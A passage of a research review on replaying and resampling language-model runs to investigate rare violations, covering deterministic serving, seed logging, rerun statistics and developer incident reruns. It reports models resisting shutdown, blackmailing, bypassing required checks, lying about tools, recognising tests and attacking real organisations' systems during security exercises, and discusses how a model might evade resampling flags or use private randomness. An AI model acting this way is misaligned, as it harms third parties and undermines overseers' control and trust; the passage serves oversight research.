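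Later measurements found larger slowdowns in some settings. Gond and colleagues found that the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used serving program, processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second on fixed sets of requests. This mode can also slow down users who don't need it. Eleven requests running together produced 931 tokens per second in the ordinary mode, but 415 when one of them needed a repeatable answer, because the slower kernels process the whole batch. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% with vLLM, a rival program.

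LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues built, first writes a stretch of text in the ordinary way and then checks it:

1. The server generates a window of tokens, for example 64, in ordinary changing batches.
2. The same model rereads the window in a single pass of fixed size, which keeps the order of addition the same every time, and computes which token should stand at each position.
3. If all the tokens agree, the server releases them to the user. Otherwise it keeps the text up to the first mismatch, inserts the checked token there, discards the rest and carries on.
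4. The server also replaces its stored intermediate results with those from the check, so that the noise cannot affect later tokens.

With one repeatable request among eleven, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, close to the 931 of ordinary inference. But a developer looking for rare violations does not know in advance which requests it will want to replay, so it would have to make every request repeatable. The two teams report different results for LLM-42 in that case. Gond and colleagues, using Llama 3.1 8B, found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one of eight workloads. Zhao and colleagues found it slower than batch-invariant kernels.

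The choice of model may explain part of the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues found that LLM-42 discarded 18% of the tokens it generated with Qwen3-8B and 45% with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that a small rounding difference can change which ones.

Their own system, CoRun, keeps the ordinary kernels and controls the batch size instead. It processes each prompt alone, then generates replies in batches of a fixed size (256 in their tests), filling empty places with dummy tokens. It also ties the random draws to the request rather than to its place in the batch, so a request that moves still gets the same draws.

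CoRun processed 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM with batch-invariant kernels. It performs best when the server is full. With a single active request, it was slower than the batch-invariant kernels once the padded batch exceeded 64 places, so it suits large test runs better than a chat service with quiet hours. All 32 test prompts gave identical results on each of three models, but the replies were at most eight tokens long. The claim that longer replies would also be identical depends on a mathematical argument that each step leaves the next one unchanged.

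### Testing the whole serving engine

Besides varying the batch size, a server may cut a long prompt into pieces, reuse stored work from an earlier request that began with the same words, or process a text all at once instead of token by token. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore define determinism for the whole system. Two requests with the same prompt and the same starting sampler state must get scores identical to the last bit, and identical tokens, at every position both have reached, whatever else the server is doing.

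They tested existing systems against this definition. The table shows how many pairs of runs gave identical scores with Gemma 3 4B. SGLang and vLLM each offer two versions of their repeatable mode, and the table uses the one with more matches.

| System | Different batches | Prompt cut into pieces | Text processed at once or token by token | Stored work reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary mode | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
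| vLLM, batch-invariant mode | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic mode | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

The results depend heavily on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, both versions of vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched every time. The test is also strict, because a difference in the last bit of a score rarely changes the token. A developer who relies on a product's deterministic mode should still test it on the model they use.

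The fourth column matters most for checking logs. A model can read a finished conversation in one pass much faster than it can write the conversation again, but in many systems the two methods give slightly different scores.

Vosti, which Qin and colleagues built to meet their definition, chooses its kernels in advance and keeps them fixed while running. It reuses stored work only after checking that the earlier text matches token for token. It passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and a machine-checked proof covers the parts that schedule requests and manage stored work. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but took longer to complete whole sessions than SGLang's deterministic mode or the ordinary mode of either vLLM or SGLang.

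The proof assumes that the compiler and the chip work correctly. It also shows only that the output repeats, not that it is right. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine returning only zeros would satisfy the definition.

### The same chip and a different chip

A model's run can be repeated exactly on matching hardware. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe a commercial system that lets outsiders rerun a model's work and penalise an operator whose output does not match. They ran 1,000 prompts on two separate machines with Nvidia H100 chips and identical software. After each run, they computed a hash of the prompt, scores and tokens, which is a short code that changes if any of that data changes. The hashes matched in all 10,000 runs. They report that their main kernels ran at 95% to 98% of the usual speed.

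During testing, they traced some unrepeatable results to faulty memory, which they dealt with by turning on error correction.

The scores differed by about one part in ten million between H100 chips and the older A100, and none of the hashes matched. Even a tiny change in a score changes the hash, so the text did not necessarily change every time. But an exact replay requires the same kind of chip, so a developer that wants to replay old incidents has to keep some of its old hardware.

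### Checking text despite the noise

A developer without matching hardware can still check whether a text came from the model and seed on record. In Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, a trusted copy of the model processes the recorded text in one pass, so a mismatch at one position does not affect the next. The method does this instead of regenerating the text because, even if each token had an independent 98% chance of matching, a 100-token reply would match in full only 13% of the time.

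At each position, the checker uses the seed to regenerate the noise values that the sampler added to the scores, and works out which token it would have picked. It then computes how far the recorded token fell short:

δ = [ℓ(v) + T·g(v)] − [ℓ(c) + T·g(c)]

Here c is the recorded token, v is the checker's choice, ℓ is a token's score, g is its noise value and T is the temperature. δ is zero if the two tokens are the same, and small if they differ only because rounding reversed a near-tie. A large δ suggests that something other than the stated model, settings and seed produced the recorded token. The checker limits extreme values, averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with averages from runs known to have used the stated setup.

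Karvonen and colleagues tested the method by deliberately introducing faults into three models. It needed at most 300 tokens to detect weights compressed to 4 bits with a score above 0.999, where 1 is perfect. With the two 8-billion-parameter models, it took about 100 to 500 tokens to detect a wrong seed and about 1,000 to 5,000 to detect a subtler fault, compression of the stored intermediate results. The method worked less well with Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest runs came from several kinds of hardware, and the basic version could not reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0.

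Without the seed, a checker can only test whether the text was probable. Karvonen and colleagues found that this method needed five to ten times as many samples as checking with the seed to detect some faults, and that a dishonest provider could defeat it by adjusting the temperature. With the seed, usually only two or three tokens are possible wherever the original run and the checker's rerun disagree, so if a text passes, little of its randomness can have come from another source.

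The method tests the serving system rather than the model's conduct, so a harmful token passes the check if the model really produced it with the recorded seed. The averages are also weak evidence about any single token. If a violation depended on one near-tie between two tokens, the checker might not be able to tell whether the recorded draw or rounding noise had decided it.

### What to record for an agent

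An agent's run depends on more than the sampler. A developer who wants to repeat one needs the following records.

| What can vary | What to record |
|---|---|
| The sampler's draws | The seed, the type of generator, the temperature and any limits such as top-p |
| Software | Exact versions of the model, serving program, drivers and mathematical libraries |
| Hardware | The type of chip and how the model was divided among several chips |
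| Order of addition | The deterministic mode in use or, without one, the batches the request shared |
| Input | The whole text, including hidden instructions, timestamps and order numbers |
| Tool results | Every result in full, in the order in which it arrived |
| Clock | Every time that the agent or its code read |
| Random numbers the agent fetched | The numbers, or the seed of the tool that made them |

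Alves and colleagues include the software package, chip type, driver version, sampling settings and seed in each request. They can also attach a hash of any outside documents and tool results. The hash makes it possible to check later that nobody has altered this material, but replaying the run requires the material itself.

Random numbers from outside the sampler come closest to giving an agent private randomness. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) explains that Linux and similar operating systems collect physical noise, such as heat fluctuations and the timing of keystrokes, and use it to seed a secure generator that any program can read. An agent that can run code on such a computer can therefore get random numbers that its developer did not choose.

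A log of tool results captures any number that a tool returns to the model. But an agent could write a program that draws a number and issues a refund only if the number is below 0.0001. The log would then show the program, and therefore the odds of a refund, but might not show the number drawn. To repeat the outcome, the developer has to run the agent's code in a closed environment with a seeded generator and a clock that the developer sets. The developer can then also rehearse the run, because the numbers are fixed in advance.

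### What customers can set and see

Customers of commercial services have much less information about whether a run can be repeated. OpenAI's programming guide *Advanced usage* describes a seed setting and a system fingerprint, a code that responses can include to represent the setup the model is running on. If the fingerprint changes, the same seed may give a different answer. Microsoft warns that longer outputs are generally less repeatable, as one would expect if a single changed token alters the text after it.

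According to OpenAI's current reference pages, the available settings depend on the model, particularly for newer reasoning models. One reply in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* argues that the seed setting is pointless when the model's probabilities change from run to run.

In some cases, customers can also see some of the probabilities a model samples from, though not the random draw that selects each token. OpenAI offers a setting that returns the log probability of each token in a reply, and another that makes chosen tokens more or less likely, up to banning or forcing them.

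Outsiders also cannot run Token-DiFR on a closed model, because they do not have its weights. For models with downloadable weights, Karvonen and colleagues suggest checking a provider at temperature zero, where no seed is needed. A dishonest provider could pass by running the model properly only at that setting.

### Protecting the generator

Reusable seeds help an overseer only if nobody else can predict or change them. An outsider who had the model's weights and knew the next seed could search privately for a message that would lead to a harmful reply. Someone who could alter the random number generator could cause a rare violation at will.

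Prabhu and colleagues surveyed the random number generators in popular machine-learning software and found several weak defaults. Keras, a library for building models, uses the fixed text "global_seed" as its default seed. Some other programs use the system time. An attacker who knows such a program's start time to within ten seconds has only about ten million seeds to try, even if the clock counts microseconds.

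The protective tool RNGGuard scans a library's source code for every function that depends on random numbers and replaces unsafe calls while the program runs. In a test on an image-recognition model, this lengthened one round of training from 15 seconds to 22. A second mode, which checks statistically whether the numbers look right, took 132 seconds. In a separate test of privacy-protecting training, the time was 55 seconds without the tool and 571 with it. Checking only every tenth sequence, in parallel with the training, reduced this to 108 seconds.

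Prabhu and colleagues tested RNGGuard on training rather than text generation. The slowdown would probably matter less in text generation, since Karvonen and colleagues note that sampling is a small part of the computation. A more basic weakness of statistical checks is that insecure generators can pass them too, because the numbers a seed produces look just as random after the seed is stolen.

When a call doesn't specify a random number generator, RNGGuard supplies one seeded from the operating system's physical noise. Neither outsiders nor the developer can guess that seed, so a developer who uses such a tool in the sampler has to save each seed before the run starts in order to repeat the run exactly.

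## What repeated runs prove about a suspicious action

To learn how likely a suspicious action was, a developer has to resample the run, restart it from different points, or edit the input, and then judge how much the results prove.

### What a count of reruns can establish

If an action has probability p on each run, the chance that it never appears in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. This drops to 5% when n is about 3/p, which gives the earlier figure of 30,000 runs for a one-in-10,000 action.

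If the model never repeats a suspicious action in 100 reruns, the action's rate is probably below 3%, but it could still be 1% or one in a million. If the model repeats it in 40 of 100 reruns, the rate is probably between 31% and 50%. Four times as many reruns would halve the width of that range.

An estimate of how often the model takes the action should exclude the original incident, because that incident is the reason the developer did the reruns. If the true rate is one in 10,000 and none of 100 reruns repeats the action, including the incident gives one case in 101 runs, or about 1%, which is a hundred times too high.

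### Comparing one draw with another

A few reruns can still reveal that an action was unusual. If an action has probability p at some point in a run, each independent redraw from that point repeats it with probability p, so rare actions are less likely to recur than habitual ones. The table shows how this works if a developer redraws ten times and flags any action that never recurs.

| Probability of the action at that point | Chance that one new draw repeats it | Chance that none of ten new draws repeats it |
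|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 90.4% |
| 10% | 10% | 34.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 in 10 billion |

The developer has to compare actions, such as the amount and recipient of a refund, because two draws seldom produce the same wording. This comparison can flag a harmful action even if nobody recognises it as harmful, but it also flags harmless oddities. If a model does something odd but harmless in one step out of 100 and commits a violation in one out of 10,000, the developer will get about 90 harmless flags for each violation.

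A model could avoid these flags by misbehaving more often, but ordinary tests would then catch it. If it misbehaves 50% of the time, six tests have a 98% chance of catching it. The two checks therefore complement each other when the random draw determines whether the model misbehaves.

Repeated runs on the same input don't help distinguish a model's general tendency from behavior triggered by a detail of that input. For example, if a timestamp of 417 triggers fraud, the fraud will recur in all ten new runs and look like something the model does regardless of the timestamp.

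### Where to restart the run

The probability of an action also depends on the point the developer reruns the task from. Suppose a support agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of opening an outdated staff note early in its task. If it reads the note, it issues an improper refund 95% of the time, and otherwise it never does. The probability of the refund is about one in 1,050 from the start of the task but 95% from just after the agent reads the note, so a developer who compares draws at that later point will see nothing unusual.

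The same problem arises when a model writes a random-looking string and bases its choice on it, because resampling from a point after the string will mostly produce the same choice.

A developer can look for the step that made the action likely by restarting the run from several points and measuring how often the action follows. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a blog post on investigating why models take harmful actions, suggests something like a binary search for long runs. The developer restarts halfway through, then searches the earlier half if the action is already likely at that point, or the later half if it isn't. With 100 reruns per restart point, a 64-step run takes six rounds and 600 reruns, instead of the 6,400 needed to test every step. The search works well if one step causes most of the increase, but it can mislead if the probability rises gradually or goes up and down.

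Restarting partway through a model's written reasoning can also show which statements affect its decision. *Thought Branches* (2025) applied this to models that blackmail someone in a test scenario. When a sentence is replaced, the same idea often returns a few sentences later, so the method keeps resampling to keep the idea out. With this method, statements about self-preservation had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail, though a developer who had only read the reasoning might have blamed them. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the victim about his affair, had more effect.

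### Replacing one action and adding a placebo

Restarting a run and changing an action can show whether the change alters the outcome, but the outcome might have been different on a second attempt anyway. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) deals with this by adding a placebo.

Their agents work in a simulated back office for an online shop, where they issue refunds, send emails and correct stock records. When an agent fails a task, another model reads the record of the run, picks one step and proposes a replacement action. The test then has three stages:

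1. The program restores the simulation to its state before that step by repeating every recorded action and checking that each result matches exactly.
2. It carries out the replacement action and lets the original agent finish the task, five times.
3. It restores the same state again, repeats the agent's own original action, and lets the agent finish another five times. This is the placebo.

The score, called causal repair, is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the placebo. The table lists three answers for one failed run, in which the agent sent a customer an incomplete email.

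| Step | Replacement action | Successes with replacement | Successes with placebo | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
| 42 | Refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |
| 43 | Send a fuller email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |

The agent's own actions led to success three times in five from step 42, but only once in five from step 43. With so few runs this could be chance, but it shows why the placebo has to start from the same step as the replacement.

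Across 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps each, Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair score of 13 models. It scored 51.3 points, with a 95% range of 40 to 63, and the lowest score was 32.3. The ranking means little, because none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. There were five failures that no model repaired.

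When the program picked a step at random and repeated the agent's own action, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this placebo, a worthless diagnosis would have received credit for all of those successes. Its causal repair was −0.6 points, close to the expected zero.

A placebo control is even more important when the violation is rare. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, almost any edit will seem to fix the problem, because a rerun without the edit would also be clean 99.99% of the time.

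ReplayRCA provides little evidence about rare violations, because Canale and Soulis excluded failures that did not recur. They included a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and succeeded at most 20% of the time when the program restarted the run at its first irreversible action and repeated that action. The failures were honest mistakes in a single simulated environment. A successful repair also does not necessarily identify the original cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, a correction at either step can work.

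Diagnosing a failure afterwards can be easier than preventing it. In a second test, supervising models watched runs live and could replace one irreversible action, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol's causal repair was 45.2 points when it diagnosed finished runs and 30.6 points when it supervised the same runs live. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two.

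### Fluke, confusion or settled disposition

Even an accurate measure of how often a model takes a suspicious action does not explain why it does so. The action may be a fluke, an unlikely output with no stable cause. It may come from confusion, where the model does harm without recognising it as a violation. Or it may reflect a disposition, a tendency that persists across situations and depends on what the action achieves. The table shows what to expect under each explanation.

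| Rerun | Fluke | Confusion | Settled disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same input, new seeds | Action rarely returns | Action often returns | Action often returns |
| Instructions made clearer | Still rare | Action disappears | Action continues |
| Names and wording changed | Still rare | Rate may change a lot | Rate stays similar |
| More to gain from the action | No change | Little change | Rate rises |

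The first row applies only if the disposition is strong enough to show. If a model deliberately misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, the misbehavior will look like a fluke when the developer resamples the input. To tell the two apart, the developer would have to vary the stakes or the risk of discovery in the input and see whether the rate changes. Detecting a difference between rates of 65% and 35% with 80% reliability takes about 40 runs of each version, but detecting a difference between rates of one and two in 10,000 takes about 235,000.

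Most investigations have therefore studied common behaviour. In one well-known case, models disable a shutdown mechanism so that they can finish a task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* found that, in Gemini 2.5 Pro, this resistance disappeared when the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority. The result fits confusion about priorities better than a drive for self-preservation, at least in that model and setting.

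*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. How often models resisted differed greatly between models and depended on how clearly and strongly the prompt worded the instruction to allow shutdown. Models also obeyed that instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Compliance under one clarified prompt therefore does not rule out resistance in other settings.

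Several causes can also act together. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. One of the company's files revealed that its main client used its product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. The model blew the whistle in 65% of runs, usually by adding a warning to the email. When the researchers replaced the file's contents with something mundane, the model never blew the whistle. Removing only the ethical concerns lowered the rate to 35%, and the rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several possible motives at once.

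Changing the country to Sweden had no effect by itself, but it lowered the rate once the researchers had removed other motives. Testing one edit at a time would have missed this. Warnings also varied with the recipient, appearing in 88% of the model's emails to the company's board, 23% of those to a regulator and 11% of those to landlords. Concern about surveillance would not explain this pattern by itself, and Aditya and Gerson suggest that the recipient's financial stake played a part.

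An explanation for a suspicious action should make predictions that further runs could disprove. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a coding task in which Kimi K2 Thinking bypassed a required check in 13% of runs instead of fixing a long list of errors. If the model was avoiding effort, shorter lists should have led to fewer workarounds, and they did. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised another person to leave the errors alone, but it never did. The researchers also let it choose how broadly a reviewer would check its work. It did not choose a narrow review more often after cheating, so they found no sign that it was hiding anything. They warn that the model might have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice.

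An edit can fail to remove the factor it targets or accidentally change something else, so *Model Incrimination* relies on agreement between independent experiments. After a reader challenged another case in *Why did my model do that?*, involving OpenAI's o3, one of the researchers agreed that the evidence was consistent with confusion but "far from conclusive". In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that many studies describing misaligned models in human terms need stronger evidence before safety decisions can be based on them.

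Some of this work can be automated. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that samples 30 responses to each prompt, looks for unexpected behaviour and tests explanations with 5 to 15 edited prompts. The researchers used the results to check three tools that read a model's internal activity. A model with one of these tools predicted the effect of an edit no better than one that only read the transcript. Running the edited prompt is therefore still the best way to test a claim about causes. However, if a behaviour is absent from 30 responses, that only shows that its rate is probably below about 10%.

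### Estimating rare rates with fewer runs

Brute force becomes impractical for very rare violations, so researchers have borrowed methods from engineering and statistics.

In 2025, Jones and colleagues tried to forecast from a small sample how likely the riskiest of many future queries would be to produce a harmful answer. They found that the natural logarithm of this probability tends to move closer to zero by a similar fraction with each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries typically has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The logarithm has moved a third of the way to zero, from −13.8 to −9.2. If the pattern continues, the chance is about one in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and one in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000.

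The forecasting method fits the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the sample. In forecasts of misuse among 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that future queries resemble the sample. Many of the tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer required sampling too many answers.

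Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce that number with importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change:

estimated rate = (1/k) Σ h(x) · p(x)/q(x)

Here k is the number of sampled answers, h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of that answer under the original and altered models. For example, suppose the altered model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each of those answers is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. In 500 samples, about 50 answers are harmful and each counts as 0.001, so the estimate is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would probably include no harmful answers.

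Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that one rewording of a request raised Llama 3.1 8B's chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%. A rate measured by resampling an incident may therefore apply only to the incident's exact text.

The method requires the model's weights, which a developer has, and an altered model that produces the right kind of violation. If the original model commits a rare form of fraud that the altered model almost never does, a few hundred samples will probably miss it and the estimate will be much too low. The experiments covered single replies from models that do not reason before answering.

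Importance sampling keeps the prompt fixed and estimates how often an unlucky draw leads to harm. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, a method that instead searches for unusual prompts in stages, using only the model's answers. One test was meant to estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce at least 20,000 tokens in response to artificially generated prompts.

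The first 1,000 prompts were random, and a tenth of them produced answers of at least 878 tokens. The program made variations of those prompts and kept only the ones that also reached 878. A tenth of this set reached 1,719 tokens, and a tenth of the next set reached 8,118. In the final set, 33.5% reached 20,000. Multiplying the shares (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335) gives the chance that a random prompt produces an answer that long, about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 queries, and direct sampling with the same number would have found about one such answer.

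The estimate applies only to the generated prompts, which do not resemble real traffic. Using a different model to generate them changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The method also needs a scale of severity so that it can move towards a violation in steps. A long answer can be a step towards a longer one, but if an agent commits fraud only when the timestamp is 417, a timestamp of 416 is no closer to triggering the fraud than any other wrong number. This kind of search may therefore miss rare violations that an input triggers abruptly.

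### The risk of accusing an honest model

Any statistical test can make two kinds of error. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) studies repeated games in which players cooperate until a test indicates that someone has broken the agreement. The test can lead them to punish a player who kept the agreement (a Type I error) or can miss one who broke it (a Type II error).

Wrongful accusations can outnumber correct ones when misconduct is uncommon. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 suspicious incidents are deliberate, and a test flags 80% of those but also 5% of the innocent ones. It would flag 8 deliberate incidents and about 50 innocent ones. If it flagged only 0.1% of the innocent incidents and still caught 8 deliberate ones, about nine in ten flagged incidents would be deliberate, but a stricter test usually misses more real cases. An action's rarity is not evidence of intent either, because a heavily used model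 also produces many innocent accidents that are just as rare.

Investigators may also be tempted to keep adding runs until the evidence looks strong enough. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a method for judging whether an agent acted intentionally. The method adds batches of similar scenarios until it reaches a conclusion or a set limit. If a developer used an ordinary test with a 5% error rate and checked the result after each of ten equal batches, the chance of a false accusation would rise to about 19%.

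*Test-then-Punish* avoids this with tests that remain valid no matter when the player stops. A common test of this kind keeps a running score. Suppose the innocent explanation predicts one violation in 10,000 runs and the suspicious one predicts one in 1,000. The score starts at 1, rises tenfold with each violation and falls by about 0.09% with each clean run. If the innocent explanation is true, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the developer continues. Two violations within about 1,780 runs would be enough to reach 20.

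The choice of what to count also matters. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) compares how often a player makes each move with how often a given strategy would make it, and suggests using such tests to catch banned software in online poker and chess. Korakitis and Tzamos, in *Strategic Testing in Games*, argue that comparing frequencies can miss important deviations and exaggerate unimportant ones. Their test instead keeps a player's accepted winnings close to what an honest player would expect to win, while keeping false accusations within the rate the auditor will tolerate.

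The difference would be large for a support agent. If the agent starts greeting 30% of customers in a new way, the frequencies of its outputs change a lot, but nobody loses anything. If it makes a fraudulent refund of $100,000 once in 10,000 messages, the frequencies hardly change, but the average loss is $10 per message. A test based on losses would give the fraud more weight. However, Korakitis and Tzamos assume that the auditor knows the honest strategy, and nobody has a complete description of how an honest language model would act. A developer could use the model's past conduct as the standard, but would then miss any misconduct it already included.

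## How developers have rerun real conversations and incidents

Most of the reruns described so far started from tasks researchers had invented, but OpenAI and Anthropic have also rerun records of real events. At OpenAI, Williams and colleagues used real ChatGPT conversations to forecast the faults of new models. Anthropic reran parts of several incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' computer systems.

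### Forecasting faults before release

Williams and colleagues call their method Deployment Simulation. It has four steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent traffic, and keep each conversation up to that point.
2. Remove the old model's reply and have the unreleased model write a new one.
3. Have an automated grader check each new reply for 20 kinds of fault, such as inventing facts or misreporting what a tool returned.
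4. Use the share of faulty replies as the forecast. After the release, run the same grader on the new model's real replies.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. The team made its forecasts for the three earlier models retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

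The table shows some of the revised forecasts, as faults per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

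The first three forecasts were close, but the last three got the direction of change wrong. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The rates of 13 types of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, correctly predicted the direction for 7.

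The simulation did less well against the simple assumption that a new model will have the same faults as the last one. The results did not support the team's main registered hypothesis that the simulation would beat this assumption. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 faults but no better on average. Its advantage was clearer, 8 to 3, on faults whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer does not know in advance which faults those will be.

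The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. The model and traffic now matched real use, so any large gap had to come from the simulation. Most of the biggest errors remained. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the simulation used different sampling software from the real service, a difference they have since corrected.

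Each conversation gets only one new reply, so the forecasts do not show whether chance or the message decides when a fault occurs.

### What the simulation can miss

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure faults that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. For rarer faults, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the resulting bias, as in importance sampling. But oversampling cannot help if the fault depends on something that old conversations lack, such as a new tool or a recent event.

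Models often recognise tests, and the method does solve much of this problem. The team showed GPT-5.2 records of conversations and asked whether each came from a test. It answered yes for 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of records from each group of conventional tests. In game-theoretic terms, simulated conversations nearly meet the condition that an AI cannot tell tests from real tasks. However, similar averages do not rule out a subtle clue that a model could use if it looked for one.

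### Agents and invented tool results

Rerunning an agent is harder because its later steps depend on files and websites that may have changed. A log of the original tool results helps only while the new model makes the same requests as the old one. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage that the developer wants to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tool results. They tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using a coding agent. The simulating model could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of network services. GPT-5.4 then tried to tell a real continuation of each run from a simulated one. At first, it chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model had all the extra information, the error rate rose to 49.5%,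 about the rate expected from guessing.

As a further check, the researchers reran GPT-5.4's own agent runs with simulated tools and found rates of misconduct close to those in real use. This supports using simulated tools to estimate such rates. But the reruns are not exact replays, because an invented tool result can lead the agent to act differently than it would have with the real system.

### Rerunning public conversations

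Outsiders do not have OpenAI's traffic, so in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether public conversations could be used instead. They used WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users received free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to the release of their chats. The researchers had five newer models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the fault rates with those in OpenAI's private data.

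Although the WildChat conversations were two to three years old, 95% of the estimates based on them were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In the main study, Williams and colleagues found that estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private conversations. Rerunning WildChat conversations also produced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, even though the models in the original chats did not do this.

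The estimates were much worse for faults that mostly arise in agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. By one measure, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large for these faults as for the others. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools, so a model has few chances to go wrong in these ways.

Outsiders usually cannot see a model's full reasoning either. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned conduct rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealing uncertainty, which is hard to spot without knowing how sure the model was.

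They also tried the method on 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as judge. The ranking agreed with that of Petri, a tool that invents high-stakes scenarios, on 53 of 55 pairs of models. Ordinary chats may therefore reveal something about how models behave when more is at stake. But the researchers point out that both rankings may instead mostly reflect common faults, such as poor refusals and made-up facts.

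### Rerunning Anthropic's security incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents during security exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they attacked real organisations. An early search of 141,000 records had missed one of the incidents. A later search of 481 million records found all four and no others as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs in total.

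Seven runs out of 481 million is a tiny share, but the models rarely had the opportunity for such misconduct. The reruns suggest that the misconduct was due more to the unusual situation than to unlucky sampling. Anthropic took the record of a run up to a decisive moment, had the model continue from there many times, and used a grader to count the harmful actions. When a rerun covered several steps, another Claude model made up the tool results. The models often repeated what they had done. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, acted against the real company in about 69% of reruns.

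The researchers then edited the records. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Edit | Conduct measured | Without edit | With edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added signs that the network was real | Harmful action | About 45% | About 45% |
| Internal research model | Made the real company look fictional | Stopping within ten actions | 5.5% | 0% |
| Internal research model | Started its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | Stopping within ten actions | 5.5% | 100% |
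| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was years old | Acting against the company | 69% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a notice forbidding access | Acting against the company | 69% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added an instruction forbidding access | Acting against the company | 69% | 0% |

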